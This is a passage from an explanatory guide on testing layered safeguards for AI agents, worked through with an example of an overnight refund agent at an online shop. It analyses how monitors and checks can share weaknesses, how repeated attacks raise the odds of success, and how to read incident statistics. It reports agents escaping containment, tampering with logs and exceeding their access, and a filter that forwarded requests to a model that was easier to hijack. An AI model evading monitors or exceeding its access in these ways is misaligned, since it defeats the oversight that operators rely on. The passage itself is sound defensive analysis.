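Suppose the online shop does this for its refund agent, and the harm is a refund for goods that nobody returned. A monitor model compares each refund with the order record, the harness checks that the order is marked as returned, and the payment service caps refunds at £1,000 a night. The refund account holds £20,000.

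| What staff turn off or defeat | Monitor | Return check | Nightly cap | Largest loss in one night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Blocks | Blocks | Holds | £0 |
| Monitor | Off | Blocks | Holds | £0 |
| Return check | Blocks | Off | Holds | £0 |
| Nightly cap | Blocks | Blocks | Off | £0 |
| Order database, with false return marks | Allows | Allows | Holds | £1,000 |
| Administrator account | Off | Off | Off | £20,000 |

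If the staff had turned off only one layer at a time, they would have found nothing wrong. The monitor and the return check are not independent, because both rely on the order database, which the agent's credential can edit. All three layers also depend on one administrator account. Because a model's answers vary, staff should run each row many times and not take a single blocked attempt as proof.

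### Repeated attempts

Long runs give an agent more chances to go wrong, and persistence helps an attacker in the same way:

**Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^attempts**

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that makes five attempts a minute would reach 1,000 in three hours and 20 minutes.

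A weakness shared between layers can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance is 2% because the layers share a weakness that occurs independently on each attempt, about 34 attempts are enough.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so a formula that assumes they are can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose one system in 1,000 has a leaked credential and the others have no weakness. An attacker who picks one system at random has a 0.1% chance of getting in, however often they try. But an attacker who learns from each failure, as Gray Swan's Shade does, will do better than the formula predicts. A success rate averaged over many targets can't show which case applies.

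### What a clean test proves

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n representative trials produce no failures, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The bound is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000.

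Even after 3,000 trials with no misses, the true miss rate could still be high enough that an attacker with 1,000 attempts would probably succeed. Running that many trials also takes a lot of work, which helps explain why people multiply the layers' individual miss rates instead. A few hundred trials are enough to measure a layer that misses 10% of attacks, and multiplying the rates of three such layers then seems to give a combined rate of 0.1% without further testing.

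A small test can miss joint failures. The rules and a judge never missed the same harmful action on one of Yang's test sets, but the set contained only 129 such actions, so the upper bound on their joint miss rate is still about 2.3%.

Each of the 48 programs in Ron and colleagues' study first passed 200 random cases without an error, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 1.5%. In a much larger test afterwards, the programs failed on average 387 times in a million, or about 0.04%. That is within the bound, but a program with that failure rate would pass the small test about 93% of the time. Whether 0.04% matters depends on how often the program is used. At one decision a day it means a failure about every seven years, but at 2,000 decisions a day it means one every day or two.

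The trials have to resemble real use, and repeating 30 situations 100 times still covers only 30 situations. The result also applies only to the system tested. When Yang collected verdicts from one of the judges, the service answered 50 of 112 batches with a different model version from the one requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was the model name in the record of each call. An operator who doesn't log that name may be running an untested model without knowing it.

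The test also needs to define what counts as a failure. One of Yang's judges answered "review", a request for a human decision, on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. That judge misses 1.4% of the harmful actions if someone is there to review those 47, but 9.8% if nobody is, as might happen with an agent that works overnight.

### Reading rates, counts and surveys

Published rates depend heavily on which runs are included. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, while Anthropic's July review found intrusions in six of 141,006, or 0.004%. The first rate is about 1,900 times the second, but the two can't be used to compare how dangerous the agents were. AISI ran a single exercise with the internet deliberately open and counted any unsanctioned action against outsiders. Anthropic included every evaluation run in which a model could have got online, but counted only cases in which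 a model gained access to a real organisation's systems. An operator should use the rate whose conditions are closest to the planned deployment.

Some samples can't be used to estimate how often incidents occur. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) found 698 incidents in 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. That is 0.4%, but people never post most of their sessions, and they are more likely to post a strange one than a dull one.

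Incident databases usually have no denominator. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. People have to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and the report then has to reach the database and be judged to be in scope. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, only one in 64 would appear in the database. Dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers gets through more easily than slow harm that nobody connects with an AI system. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, has a similar bias towards large companies in the English-speaking world because its data come from media coverage.

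Each database also has its own rules for what to count:

- *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives a whole malware campaign one record, however many victims it has. It lists 434 records for browser agents and 186 for coding agents, but these numbers depend on who publishes, and people seldom report controls that worked.
- METR took 21 of the 24 public incidents in its catalogue from Anthropic's system cards. This probably reflects how much Anthropic discloses as well as how its models behave. METR also left out most of the more than 100 cheating solutions it found in its own tests.
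- The OECD's monitor works from news articles. In *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), it labels a laboratory study an "AI hazard" although nobody had reported any harm.
- Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) counts an event once for each company involved, so adding up the companies gives more than the number of events.

Trends are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention to AI can raise the number of reports, and familiarity can later lower it, even if the systems have not changed. These collections are still useful for choosing what to test, since one well-documented case proves that a failure is possible.

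The most alarming numbers come from surveys. A poll of 685 chief information officers for Dataiku found that 31% worldwide, and 53% in the UK, had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers (The News International, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue*, 2026). Gravitee found that about half of firms had experienced a security incident involving agents (DIGIT, *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). The research firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 2026). In a Trellix survey, 95% of enterprises had seen "insider risk" from agents (Pogorelec, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, 2026). *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), by Economist Enterprise with support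 from Rubrik, found that 98% had seen a "disruptive" incident.

Dataiku, Gravitee, Trellix and Rubrik all sell software for managing or protecting company systems, so alarming results help their business. Their surveys also asked about different things, from a broken policy with real consequences to a vague "risk".

Survey results could vary this much even if every firm answered the same question honestly, because a firm counts after a single incident. If every session carries the same small chance of an incident, running about ten times as many sessions per firm would raise the share of firms reporting one from 31% to 98%. The surveys show that such incidents are common among firms that use agents, but not how likely a particular agent is to misbehave. Trellix's average of 15 hours for detection and response may be more useful, because an operator can compare it with the result of a drill.

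### Objections to adding layers

Each layer adds software with its own flaws and often its own privileges. OpenAI's agents got out through its package service, and Anthropic's filter against cyber misuse passed requests to an older model that was easier to hijack.

This is a good argument against adding layers by habit. The operator can answer it by measuring what each layer adds. If the drill shows that a layer stops nothing the others miss, as with Yang's extra rules, and that layer needs powerful credentials to run, removing it may make the system safer.

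False confidence is harder to measure. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Staff who know a monitor exists may also check less carefully. One way to measure this is to plant harmless faults regularly and record how many of them staff catch. A falling catch rate can reveal the problem before a real incident does.

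A more serious objection is that capable agents will find the gaps faster than people can close them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging Face. But defenders can automate their search too. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for most of them. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to Ghanem.

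An operator has full access to the code and can run such tools before an attacker does. But nine of the planted flaws remained, and an attacker may need only one. If the same family of models writes the code, guards it and tests it, it may overlook the same flaw in all three roles. Automated testing therefore slows the loss of safety as agents improve, but doesn't guarantee that defenders stay ahead of attackers.

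Outside assessors can notice what insiders have stopped questioning. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues explained the agents' motives differently from both companies. But an assessment can go out of date quickly. METR assessed the companies in February and March 2026. In the 44 incidents it catalogued, it found no agent that had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence, so it judged that routine monitoring could catch them all. Wijk and colleagues reported that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs in July.

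METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, those researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. An investigation could take weeks or months, so it can improve the next deployment but not stop an agent that is already running.

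Removing access is the best defence as agents become more capable. A monitor has to recognise each bad action, which a cleverer agent may disguise better, but no agent can empty a bank account it has no way to reach. Anthropic wrongly believed its tests were offline, so staff still have to check from inside the agent's environment that the access is really gone. Removing access also reduces the agent's usefulness more than any other safeguard. The researchers' objection is therefore strong against systems that rely mainly on filters and monitors, and weaker where the operator can accept that loss and remove the dangerous permission.

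### A judgement on the refund agent

The shop now proposes to let its agent decide and pay refunds overnight, when nobody is on duty. Since the drill, staff have made two repairs. Return marks now come from a warehouse list that the agent cannot edit, and only the finance manager can change the nightly cap, using a separate account. Staff then repeated the drill and sent 600 varied hostile emails to a copy of the system. Neither test caused a bad refund.

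The first five rows below use Ghanem's criteria for how much autonomy an action should have.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| How bad is a mistake? | At most £1,000 a night while the cap holds |
| Can staff undo it? | Not reliably, because a customer may refuse to return the money |
| Is there time for a person to review it? | Yes, since a refund can wait until morning |
| Is there an independent check? | Yes, the warehouse list |
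| Can attackers influence the agent? | Yes, anyone can email it |
| What do the tests show? | A failure rate below about 0.5% per hostile email, if the test emails were representative |
| What do the layers still share? | The payment service supplies both the cap and the records that staff use to check it |

The test result is good, but if the shop receives 40 hostile emails a month, the chance that at least one succeeds could still be as high as 18%. A problem that began on a Friday evening could run for three nights and cost £3,000 before staff returned on Monday. If the payment service's cap also failed, the shop could lose the full £20,000.

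The shop should reject the proposal as it stands. Refunds are hard to recover and can wait, so under Ghanem's rules a person should approve them. As with the backlog, staff can approve the day's list at 5 p.m., and the harness can restrict the agent to that list overnight. Customers whose parcels arrive after 5 p.m. will wait an extra day.

The shop should also keep no more than £3,000 in the refund account. A typical night's refunds come to about £800, so this is enough for a weekend. The cap also limits the loss if every layer fails at once, provided the account cannot go overdrawn or be topped up automatically. Staff should repeat the drill whenever the model, the harness or the payment service changes, and suspend overnight payments if any refund appears that was not on the approved list.
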